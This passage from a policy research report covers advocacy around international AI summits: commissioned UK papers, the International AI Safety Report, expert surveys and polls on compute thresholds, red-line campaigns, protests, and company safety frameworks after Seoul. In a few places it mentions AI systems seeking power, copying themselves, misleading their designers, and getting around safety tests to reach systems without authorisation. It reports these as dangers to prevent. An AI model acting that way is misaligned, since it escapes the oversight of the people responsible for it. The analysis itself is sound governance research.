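Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's Delegate for the summit. She coordinates the overall effort and will help decide the summit's practical focus, recruit senior participants and encourage initiatives for it to launch. The communications and environment ministry leads the preparatory work with the foreign and economic ministries. Advocates can therefore approach several offices, but Gianotti is probably the most useful contact, particularly for those who want an international scientific project, since such proposals often use CERN as a model.

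The Federal Council has promised that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This promise is stricter than anything the earlier hosts are known to have announced, but it does not mention invitations, speaking slots or exhibition space, which a sponsor might want just as much.

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises input to the Swiss consultation so far, from a roundtable on 1 April that two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate and from 52 substantive written submissions. Contributors were tired of declarations and wanted pilot projects and practical tools such as audit templates. The strongest themes were open and "sovereign" infrastructure, and the effects of AI on security, humanitarian law and human rights. Several respondents complained that Switzerland lacks enough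 secure compute for regulated work. The report recommends against a "universal treaty process", which a global compute cap would need.

The exercise was not a representative survey, and its organisers have their own views, since ICT4Peace also promotes work on extreme risks. But many contributors asked for countries to classify risks and evaluate safety in compatible ways. Apollo Research and others wanted something similar at Bletchley, and the request suits a host that prefers tools to declarations. Groups that want shared tests for dangerous capabilities have a better chance of success in Geneva than those that want a cap.

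The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lets organisations announce their own "Road to Geneva" events on the summit's website, so a group without official contacts can at least get its event listed. According to the Social Science Research Council's calendar, the summit will take place alongside the UN's AI for Good summit and PAIRS, a symposium on public participation in AI, which gives groups more chances to meet delegates. Anyone who wants to add a sentence to the declaration will still need to reach its drafters well before June.

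## Commissioned reports and expert surveys on thresholds

Most advocates' papers for the summits were unsolicited. Governments also commissioned papers about the same dangers. Commissioned writers had an official readership but were usually not allowed to make recommendations.

### The British papers for Bletchley

In late October 2023 the British government published three papers to prepare delegates for Bletchley: a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, an annex on how the risks might develop, and a guide to safety practices for companies. Each carried a notice that it was not government policy.

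The officials' discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, set out both the case for a compute threshold and the main objections to it. The compute used to train AI systems had grown 55 million times in a decade, and models became predictably better at guessing the next word as developers used more of it. But nobody could predict which abilities a larger model would gain. Better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed each year, and anyone with access to a finished model could improve it cheaply. The officials concluded that the risks needed more research, and did not argue for or against a limit.

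Eight outside experts commented on the paper without endorsing it. They included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and Sara Hooker. Hooker published a well-known critique of compute thresholds the next year.

The paper also gives a clue about the drafting of the Bletchley Declaration. The leaked October draft contained a warning, missing from the final text, that AI systems might seek influence for themselves. The discussion paper has almost the same words, but attributes the worry to "some experts" and adds that others contest it. British officials therefore probably wrote the phrase in the draft, and could keep it in a paper that needed no other government's consent. (The online copy dates from April 2025, so there is a small chance that they added the wording later.)

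The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). Their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive ranged from 2025 to never, and the office warned that many of those who gave early dates had a commercial interest in the technology. The office found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though many experts thought one highly unlikely. A week later, the Bletchley roundtable on losing control of AI reached much the same conclusion.

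The office did this research between April and September 2023, so it started before Rishi Sunak met the three company heads on 24 May. This is modest evidence that part of the government was interested in the subject before the companies raised it, although the work may have changed direction after he announced the summit.

The guide for companies came closest to what campaigners wanted. In it, the UK government described risk thresholds and two steps a developer could take before training a model. The developer could tell the authorities how much compute it planned to use, where the computers were and who supplied them, and it could justify why the training run did not pose an unacceptable risk. Mark Brakel had asked governments to require such reports, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted the law to place this burden of proof on developers. The government listed both steps as options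 and stated that it was "not suggesting or mandating" any combination of them. The pledges companies made in Seoul included risk thresholds but not advance notice of compute.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a report on the state of the science. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea. The resemblance is fairly loose, because governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, while Bengio makes the final decisions on the AI report.

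The British government set out the original rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Combined with the review process for the 2026 edition, they work roughly like this:

1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers.
2. Outside specialists review early drafts.
3. A panel nominated by governments comments on a combined draft, as do senior academics, companies and civil society groups.
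4. If panel members still disagree, the chair decides, and they can have their dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Rule 11 keeps the report neutral on policy and forbids recommendations. This probably made it easier for rival governments to nominate experts, since none risked having its own expert's name on a recommendation it opposed. *Second Key Update* (2025), a shorter paper that Bengio issued between editions, includes a notice that the panel gave only technical feedback and does not endorse any regulatory approach.

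The UK government released an interim edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* in the week before the Seoul summit. The first full edition (2025) came out shortly before the Paris summit, with contributions from 96 experts and a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, but before publication OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were much better than any earlier model's. Bengio therefore added a note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments.

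The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the month of the New Delhi summit. Its scope is narrower, covering risks that arise at the frontier and leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel. Its advisory panel is also smaller, with 29 countries. The only country missing from the 2025 list is the United States, which had previously sent an official from its Department of Commerce. China is still on the panel. Avoiding recommendations was not enough to keep the United States, which has the most frontier developers, on the panel.

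The British government pays for much of this work indirectly. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute. The UK government (2025) promised to continue this support until the report has a permanent international home. Bengio wrote that the government had agreed that the scientists would be completely independent.

Some people who had sent the summits uninvited papers also worked on the report. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Lucia Velasco, the first-named author of the Oxford memo on the summit series, helped write the 2026 edition. The Gradient Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed it. Advocates who take part can influence which dangers ministers read about, but they can't use the report to recommend what to do about them.

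### What the report contributes on thresholds

In their chapter on managing risk, Bengio and colleagues treat compute as one part of a risk threshold, along with a model's capabilities, its impact and how many people it reaches. They mention that researchers discuss tracking compute and hardware, and note that red lines are hard to agree on and enforce. The chapter proposes no FLOP figure, and the rules would not have allowed one.

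Some of their findings still help one side of the argument. They write that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, which supports critics of training thresholds, although more training compute still helps. They also found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. Campaigners make the same point against company safety frameworks, and a minister may find it more persuasive in a report that makes no policy recommendations.

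There is good evidence that officials read the report. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first edition to a parliamentary committee on the day it came out. He and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, had written in its foreword that "there will be no adoption of this technology without safety". The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw went further in the 2026 foreword and singled out "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" commitments as practical approaches. But neither France nor India put thresholds in its own summit's text.

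These passages are weak evidence of influence on policy, because a foreword doesn't commit a minister to anything. The report also came too late to have inspired the two best-known compute thresholds. President Biden issued one in October 2023, and the European Parliament passed the other as part of the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the report's interim edition. Later rules could have drawn on the report, but showing that would require a citation or an account from someone who helped draft them.

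Within a few days in May 2024, Bengio published the commissioned interim report, which made no recommendations, and an uninvited article in *Science*, in which he and his co-authors argued that governments should be ready to license or halt the most capable systems. Ministers endorsed the report and have kept it going through three more summits, but they did not adopt licensing. If he had put the same demand in the report, he would probably have lost some governments' support without getting licensing adopted. But governments can easily welcome a report with no demands and then ignore it.

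### The Oxford survey

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest study of what specialists think about thresholds. In September and October 2024, the researchers, from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 people (268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers), and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

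The survey distinguished four kinds of limit. The table gives the average rating for having each kind and for one possible use of it.

| Kind of limit | What it measures | Should exist | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Compute used in training | 0.28 | Pick out systems for closer scrutiny: 0.68 |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, and whether safeguards are adequate | 1.13 | Show when a model needs more safeguards: 1.21 |
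| Risk threshold, in a narrow sense | Probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | Inform decisions about release: 1.22 |
| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 | Decide when to shut down a released system: 1.07 |

The statement that some thresholds should use compute had the widest spread of answers in the survey. Participants mostly agreed (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable, as it would under a compute cap. They were more favourable to using compute to trigger other duties, such as further risk assessment (0.97) or telling the government (0.65). They disliked the idea of a single compute threshold (−0.53), though 12.4% said they didn't know.

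They also supported pausing development in some circumstances. The average score was 0.83 for pausing when a model crosses a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards, which resembles the Seoul pledge, and 1.27 for pausing when a model crosses a red line. The two least popular statements in the survey were that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43) and that companies should set them for now and governments later (−1.03). The Seoul summit produced something close to the second arrangement, except that companies promised to take some outside advice.

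Private-sector participants were more sceptical of compute thresholds than the others, averaging −0.17 against 0.79 on using them to select systems for scrutiny. The gap is large but may come from very few people. All five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report in this comparison are multiples of 1/12, and all five for the other participants are multiples of 1/33, which suggests groups of only 12 and 33.

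### What the survey can't show

The experts chose whether to answer, and those who think thresholds are a bad idea had less reason to work through 98 statements about them. If 80% of the 166 participants agreed with a statement, agreement among everyone invited could be anywhere from 35% to 91%, depending on the views of the 213 people who did not take part. Many participants also stopped before the end, with about 160 rating the early statements and about 113 rating the last ones.

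Most of the people invited already belonged to a network that advises the OECD on policy, so the invitation list was not a random sample of AI experts either. About two thirds of those who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. The results therefore record what 166 interested people thought in autumn 2024. They don't show what share of the field, let alone the public, supports a threshold.

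Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have favoured thresholds, because they never asked directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool. They also found that some terms confused people. For example, "future-proof", one of the most popular qualities for a threshold, could mean that the number lasts or that governments update it often.

The survey is more useful for comparing answers than for measuring support. The same people liked capability thresholds but were lukewarm about compute thresholds, so general enthusiasm for thresholds can't explain the difference. Published research is similarly split. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts researchers into those who favour well-designed compute thresholds, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only with measures closer to the actual risk.

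More recent work mostly supports the last of these positions. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified to build a frontier model without crossing a training threshold: adapt a smaller model, reuse parts of an existing one, expand an existing one, or use much more compute when running the model. The paper accepts compute as a first filter but not as a way to govern a model after training. Treaty advocates still propose compute caps, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

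### The OECD's consultation and the Paris session

The OECD also consulted the public, posting six open questions on its AI website from 26 July to 1 October 2024. Of the 45 people who responded, at least three also took the expert survey. According to Schuett and colleagues, 25 objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Nineteen valued compute as an indication of capability before a model exists, and 12 liked that it is easy to quantify. Three thought compute thresholds were enough on their own, four strongly opposed them, and 26 wanted to combine them with something else.

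This group was even more self-selected than the survey's, since participants had to find the consultation, log in and write out their answers. The two groups' agreement is mildly reassuring, because open questions let people raise objections that the survey's designers hadn't thought of. But both groups had probably read the same few papers. Consultation participants most often recommended *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Schuett had co-written.

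The survey and consultation appear to be part of the work on thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul. The British AI institute and the OECD followed them with a session at the Paris summit, with participants from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the campaign group SaferAI, and the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes their discussion.

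Participants discussed whether AI could copy aviation's approach, in which the American regulator limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. Aircraft makers can't test this directly, since it would take about three billion flight hours without a failure to show it with 95% confidence. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. Some participants pointed out that nobody has comparable rates for frontier AI systems, which are new, keep changing, have many uses and have little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

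Participants also found it hard to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability. A government might decide what annual chance of a major attack it would accept, but a company needs to know which test score corresponds to that chance. The session ended with open questions about measurement, coordination and what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

### Red lines from Chinese and Western scientists

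The International Dialogues on AI Safety are something between an expert commission and an advocacy campaign. Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Because the group had no government mandate, it could make demands, which the four conveners could not do in their work on the International AI Safety Report.

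In Beijing in March 2024, the group agreed on five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions to unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

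None of these lines depends on compute, so a model's size does not determine whether it crosses them. A regulator would have to decide what "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" mean before testing for them. The lines also mix what a system can do with what it does. A laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself, but whether it will seek power depends on how it behaves outside the test.

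At later meetings, the scientists turned to enforcement. In Venice in September 2024 they asked for emergency planning between countries and research on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that governments could verify.

The Future of Life Institute proposed the five dangers on the Beijing list as red lines for the Paris summit. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, issued two months after the Beijing meeting, overlaps with the list on weapons, deception and unauthorised copying. The scientists may have influenced the ministers, but in October 2023 the British guide for companies had already listed all three as things to test for. China's government did not sign the ministerial statement, even though prominent Chinese scientists had just agreed to stricter language in Beijing.

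## Open letters, protests and polls timed to the summits

Many advocates could not join an expert panel or reach the officials drafting a declaration. They tried to influence the summits through the public instead, with open letters, protests and opinion polls. Several leaders repeated the campaigners' warnings, but the summit texts contain little of what the campaigners demanded.

### The two letters of 2023

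In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter. Stein-Perlman (2023) reproduced its text in *FLI open letter* and listed coverage by eight large news organisations, including the New York Times and the BBC.

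The institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop other AI research or withdraw products already on sale. The letter was therefore milder than Andrea Miotti's later treaty, which would have banned GPT-4 itself. The pause would still have been hard to apply because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so a competitor could not be sure whether its own model was larger. The proposed six months ended in September 2023 without any leading company announcing a pause.

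The second letter, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, was a single sentence. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 in all. Because it included no specific policy demands, the heads of AI companies could sign it and continue training larger models.

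Politicians could quote the sentence just as safely. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted it in her State of the Union address that September. Rishi Sunak quoted it on 26 October, six days before the Bletchley summit, in a speech that also said Britain would not rush to regulate. PauseAI (2023), a new campaign group, had drawn a very different conclusion in June, when it cited the sentence and urged Sunak to lead a pause in the development of more powerful models.

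British officials also put the sentence, almost word for word, into an opinion poll. Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries in October 2023 for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country.

This is good evidence that the extinction statement got governments' attention, but weak evidence that it affected the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm without mentioning extinction. The statement may have encouraged Sunak to press for the word "catastrophic", but he had also heard similar warnings from company heads and his own advisers.

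### Protests outside the summits

PauseAI and its allies planned protests in seven places in six countries for 21 October 2023, including London, San Francisco and Boston. Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, called this the largest AI safety protest to date, although her announcement gives the number of locations and not the number of protesters. The summit's host had already rejected the main demand, a pause. A PauseAI press release quotes Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, saying that a pause "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls".

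On the first day of the summit, PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park, asking companies to support a pause in principle, even if they felt locked in a race, and delegates to put safety before economic growth. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described high metal fences and road blocks that kept her too far away to see the park's grass. Delegates may hardly have noticed the protest. In London, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) paid for a few billboards in favour of a pause on scaling, and Control AI ran a bigger campaign.

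PauseAI organised more protests before the Seoul and Paris summits, but again failed to get a pause into either summit's text. Notes from one Bletchley roundtable do mention a possible pause, though nothing connects that passage to the protesters.

In late February 2026, days after the New Delhi summit, a broader coalition marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that the marchers' concerns ranged from safety to jobs, democracy and art. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told them they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. A broad coalition can bring out more people, but an artist worried about copyright and a researcher worried about extinction would want different clauses in a summit agreement.

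### What the polls asked

Campaigners used polls to argue that voters would support limits on AI. *Taking control*, Miotti and Akash Wasil's paper for the Bletchley summit, said that its proposals had strong support among the British and American public, and that 82% preferred slowing down AI development. The 82% figure covers only Americans. It comes from a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters in July 2023 for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates caution. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* says the institute wants to use public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

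The question was also worded more mildly than the summary suggests. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a regularly updated collection of polls, reports that 82% of respondents chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" over "We should speed up development" after reading brief arguments. Someone happy with the current pace could have chosen "slowly and deliberately". In the same poll, 72% favoured slowing down when asked about it directly, and AIPI used this lower figure in its own announcement.

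British voters were less keen than Americans on slowing AI. Control AI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 57% supported slowing the growth of AI's capabilities and 24% opposed it. Miotti and Wasil used other results from this poll, such as the 78% who wanted a global watchdog, but gave only the American figure for slowing down. A British minister reading their summary could easily have overestimated how many British voters wanted a slowdown.

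Comparing these results with polls for news organisations helps show how much the sponsor matters. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and an Economist poll published by YouGov (2026) covered the pace of AI without a campaign group paying for the questions. The table also includes a poll by the research company Public First, which AI Impacts warns may have an agenda.

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
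|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Go "slowly and deliberately", or speed up | 82% slowly, 8% speed up |
| AIPI, same poll | 1,001 US voters | Slow down, or develop more quickly | 72% slow down, 12% more quickly |
| Control AI, October 2023 | British voters | Support or oppose slowing the growth of capabilities | 57% support, 24% oppose |
| Public First, March 2023 | 2,052 Americans | Slow down, keep the same pace, or accelerate | 33% slow down, 39% same pace, 11% accelerate |
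| Axios Harris, 2025 | Americans | Go slowly and get it right, or go quickly and accept mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | Americans | AI is advancing too quickly, at the right pace, or too slowly | 65% too quickly, 22% right pace, 1% too slowly |

A poll's wording seems to affect the result more than its sponsor does. Axios Harris was not promoting a campaign, but its poll offered a choice much like AIPI's and got a similar result. Support for slowing down was far lower in the Public First poll, which let people choose the current pace. The 2026 poll also had a middle option, yet most people still thought AI was moving too fast. Concern about the pace may have grown in the three years between those two polls, though thinking AI is advancing too quickly is not quite the same as wanting it to slow down.

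Support for a pause depends on wording too. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter, and 69% supported it while 13% opposed it. But the question began by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and gave no argument against one. AI Impacts lists three other results from that year:

- 58% to 23% in a YouGov follow-up eight days later, with modified questions;
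- 51% to 25% when the research group Rethink Priorities showed people messages from both sides;
- 49% to 25% when AIPI asked about a "legally enforced" pause.

In each poll, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more. Campaigners can therefore fairly claim that more people supported a pause than opposed it, but not that two thirds of Americans would have supported it after hearing the objections. An outright ban had much less support, with only 24% telling Public First that banning new AI research was a good idea.

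On compute, Control AI found that 74% of British voters wanted companies to register large training runs, 8% did not and 18% didn't know. This result is the closest to the reporting duties that Mark Brakel proposed for Bletchley. For the Paris summit, Control AI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reported that 82% of 2,344 adults wanted the government's AI institute to make testing mandatory for advanced models. Control AI describes one question as a choice between an "unregulated approach" and a framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If the question used similar wording, few people would have chosen the unregulated approach.

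Governments can use polls in much the same way. The British government asked in its nine-country survey whether people would support a government-backed AI safety institute, and 62% in Britain said yes. Sunak announced the institute less than two weeks after the interviews ended. The result may have reassured him, but his government had presumably thought of the institute before commissioning the survey.

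Even a large majority in a poll on AI may put little pressure on ministers, because a government could ignore it without losing many votes. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) found that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue, and that people worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

### The end-of-2026 deadline for red lines

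Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. In their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), they asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates.

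More than 300 people and 90 organisations have signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, by its own count. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, joined as a company.

The organisers leave scientists and diplomats to define the red lines. Their examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons, building systems that can copy themselves without permission, and building systems that nobody can shut down. None of the examples involves a compute threshold.

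The call demands working red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the deadline, but the organisers' plan was slower. Governments could have endorsed a first set in New Delhi in February 2026 and refined it at the UN dialogue in July. A UN resolution or ministerial statement would have opened the way to treaty negotiations by the end of the year, but the red lines would not yet have been enforceable.

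As of 5 December 2026, governments have not reached an agreement, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention risk. The organisers report contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops that each identified the same six areas of danger. They present this as a sign of convergence, but the same campaign convened all six workshops.

Governments paid more attention in September. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 21 September the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, in which leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before release. They also proposed considering a UN institution to convene governments when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. The statement is not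 binding and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

The leaders' proposal resembles part of what the red lines campaign wanted. But the leaders cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and these incidents might have prompted the statement even without the campaign.

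In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the campaign's organisers welcomed the leaders' statement and urged governments to open negotiations on thresholds "now", so the treaty talks they had planned for the end of the year still had no start date. Their first priority had become a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' call but said the urgency required practical solutions.

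In November, governments extended talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, to 2028. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that they had not committed to binding rules after 14 years of talks. Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That could take until November 2027, almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

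### Do demands for a pause help insiders?

Advocates disagree about whether public demands for a pause help or hurt the people who deal with officials. Some hope for what sociologists call a positive radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. For example, mandatory testing might seem like a small request next to a halt on all large training runs. Others worry that officials will associate everyone who talks about extreme risks with the protesters and stop inviting them.

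Campaigners also think that insiders can't win on their own. Elmore's announcement of the October 2023 protests attributes the lack of strict legislation to lobbying, on the grounds that politicians were mostly meeting the heads of AI companies. If that is right, advocates at a roundtable are competing with far better-connected people, and visible public concern may be one of their few advantages.

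The order of events is consistent with a radical flank effect. The pause letter came six months before Anthropic's first scaling policy and 14 months before companies promised in Seoul to stop if they could not control a model's risks. Evan Hubinger defended scaling policies as a more realistic way to get a pause. But companies had their own reasons to prefer a promise whose terms they could set, and might have made it without the letter.

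In July 2026 more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders asked the American government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Years of calls for a pause may have made this request seem moderate, but the reason the signatories gave was that they could be close to automating AI research.

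There is little sign that prominent people lost access by signing the pause letter. Ian Hogarth and Bengio both signed it, and afterwards Hogarth ran the British taskforce and Bengio led the summit's scientific report. The British government's list of participants at Bletchley includes the Future of Life Institute and Conjecture, the AI company where Miotti worked, while PauseAI's protesters stood outside the fence. Expertise and contacts seem to explain who got in better than opinions about a pause do. The Future of Life Institute had also left the pause out of its recommendations for the summit, so its invitation doesn't show that officials would have welcomed someone who kept asking for one.

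Neither Clifford's public rejection of a pause nor the press attacks on "doomers" around Sunak shows an official excluding a moderate because of what protesters had said, though those who fear a loss of access can cite both. Clifford rejected a policy rather than the people proposing it, and the press mostly objected to the advisers' funding and connections.

Experiments on other movements give only limited reason to think that PauseAI increases support for more moderate groups. In 2022 the social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical group could increase support for moderates in the animal rights and climate movements. The effect came from radical tactics, such as property destruction, not radical goals. PauseAI mostly pursues a radical goal through ordinary marches and placards, a combination that did little for moderates in those experiments. The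 participants were also members of the public, who may react differently from a minister deciding whom to invite to a summit.

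## Whether companies kept their Seoul commitments

Most of the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul have published a safety framework, many of them shortly before the Paris deadline. The companies also promised to stop if a model is too dangerous, but few frameworks contained a firm version of that promise. Anthropic, which had one of the firmer versions, withdrew it in February 2026.

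### Who published a framework

METR keeps a public index of safety frameworks. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories.

| | Framework | Other document | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen original signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
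| Four that joined later | Magic, Nvidia | None | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for on-device AI. METR doesn't count either among the twelve, although the March edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) called them similar documents published in response to Seoul. Including both would bring the count to fourteen.

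The three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI) all failed to publish their frameworks. So did Mistral, which is more surprising because the French government hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due. Mistral was the obvious company for France to press if it had wanted to enforce the deadline.

The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog group, used a stricter test. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The ITU's breakdown of the group's tracker lists six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

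METR counts ten of the original signatories as having published a framework, while the Midas Project counts ten as having failed. Both counts can be right because a company could publish a framework that left out part of what it had promised. Meta and xAI are in both groups, and xAI's framework was still a draft. The six that fell short are probably the six original signatories without a framework on METR's list, since the totals match. Even full compliance did not earn an A, because the Midas Project also graded quality and found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

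### How much the summit added

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's dates from September 2023 and OpenAI's from December 2023, so the summit can't have caused either. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit opened, so the approaching meeting may have affected the timing.

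Magic is a doubtful case too. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, counted four published frameworks and another thirteen companies that had signed in Seoul but had not yet published one. Sixteen companies had signed, so one of the four frameworks must have come from a company outside that group, almost certainly Magic, which may have published before it joined the pledge.

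The summit may have prompted the frameworks of the remaining eight companies: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI and Nvidia. All but Nvidia were original signatories, so seven of the thirteen original signatories that owed a framework delivered one.

The timing suggests that having a fixed date for the next summit made companies more likely to keep their promises. An early 2025 copy of METR's index lists eleven frameworks, compared with the four that Alaga and colleagues had counted in September 2024. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft the same month. Ministers missed the same deadline for their proposals on thresholds, probably because their promise was less specific. Each company had promised to publish a document, and anyone could check whether it had done so.

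Companies had other reasons to publish. The EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI both call for frameworks, but neither was finished until later in 2025, so neither required one in February. Companies could see regulation coming, however, and may have wanted to prepare. This explanation is strongest for Nvidia, which had still not published when METR made the early 2025 copy. Companies may also have imitated one another. Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and the companies that followed could have felt the same pressure.

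Companies that never signed offer a rough comparison. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed in Seoul nor published a framework. But companies already willing to publish were presumably more willing to sign, and the Chinese companies that did sign haven't published either. The summit probably led several companies, and plausibly no more than eight, to publish a framework or to publish it sooner.

### What the frameworks contain

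The most detailed assessment comes from Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, who scored all twelve frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings:

- risk identification, including whether the company looks for dangers nobody has listed yet;
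- risk analysis and evaluation, including how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk;
- risk treatment, meaning security, safeguards against misuse and measures to keep control of a model;
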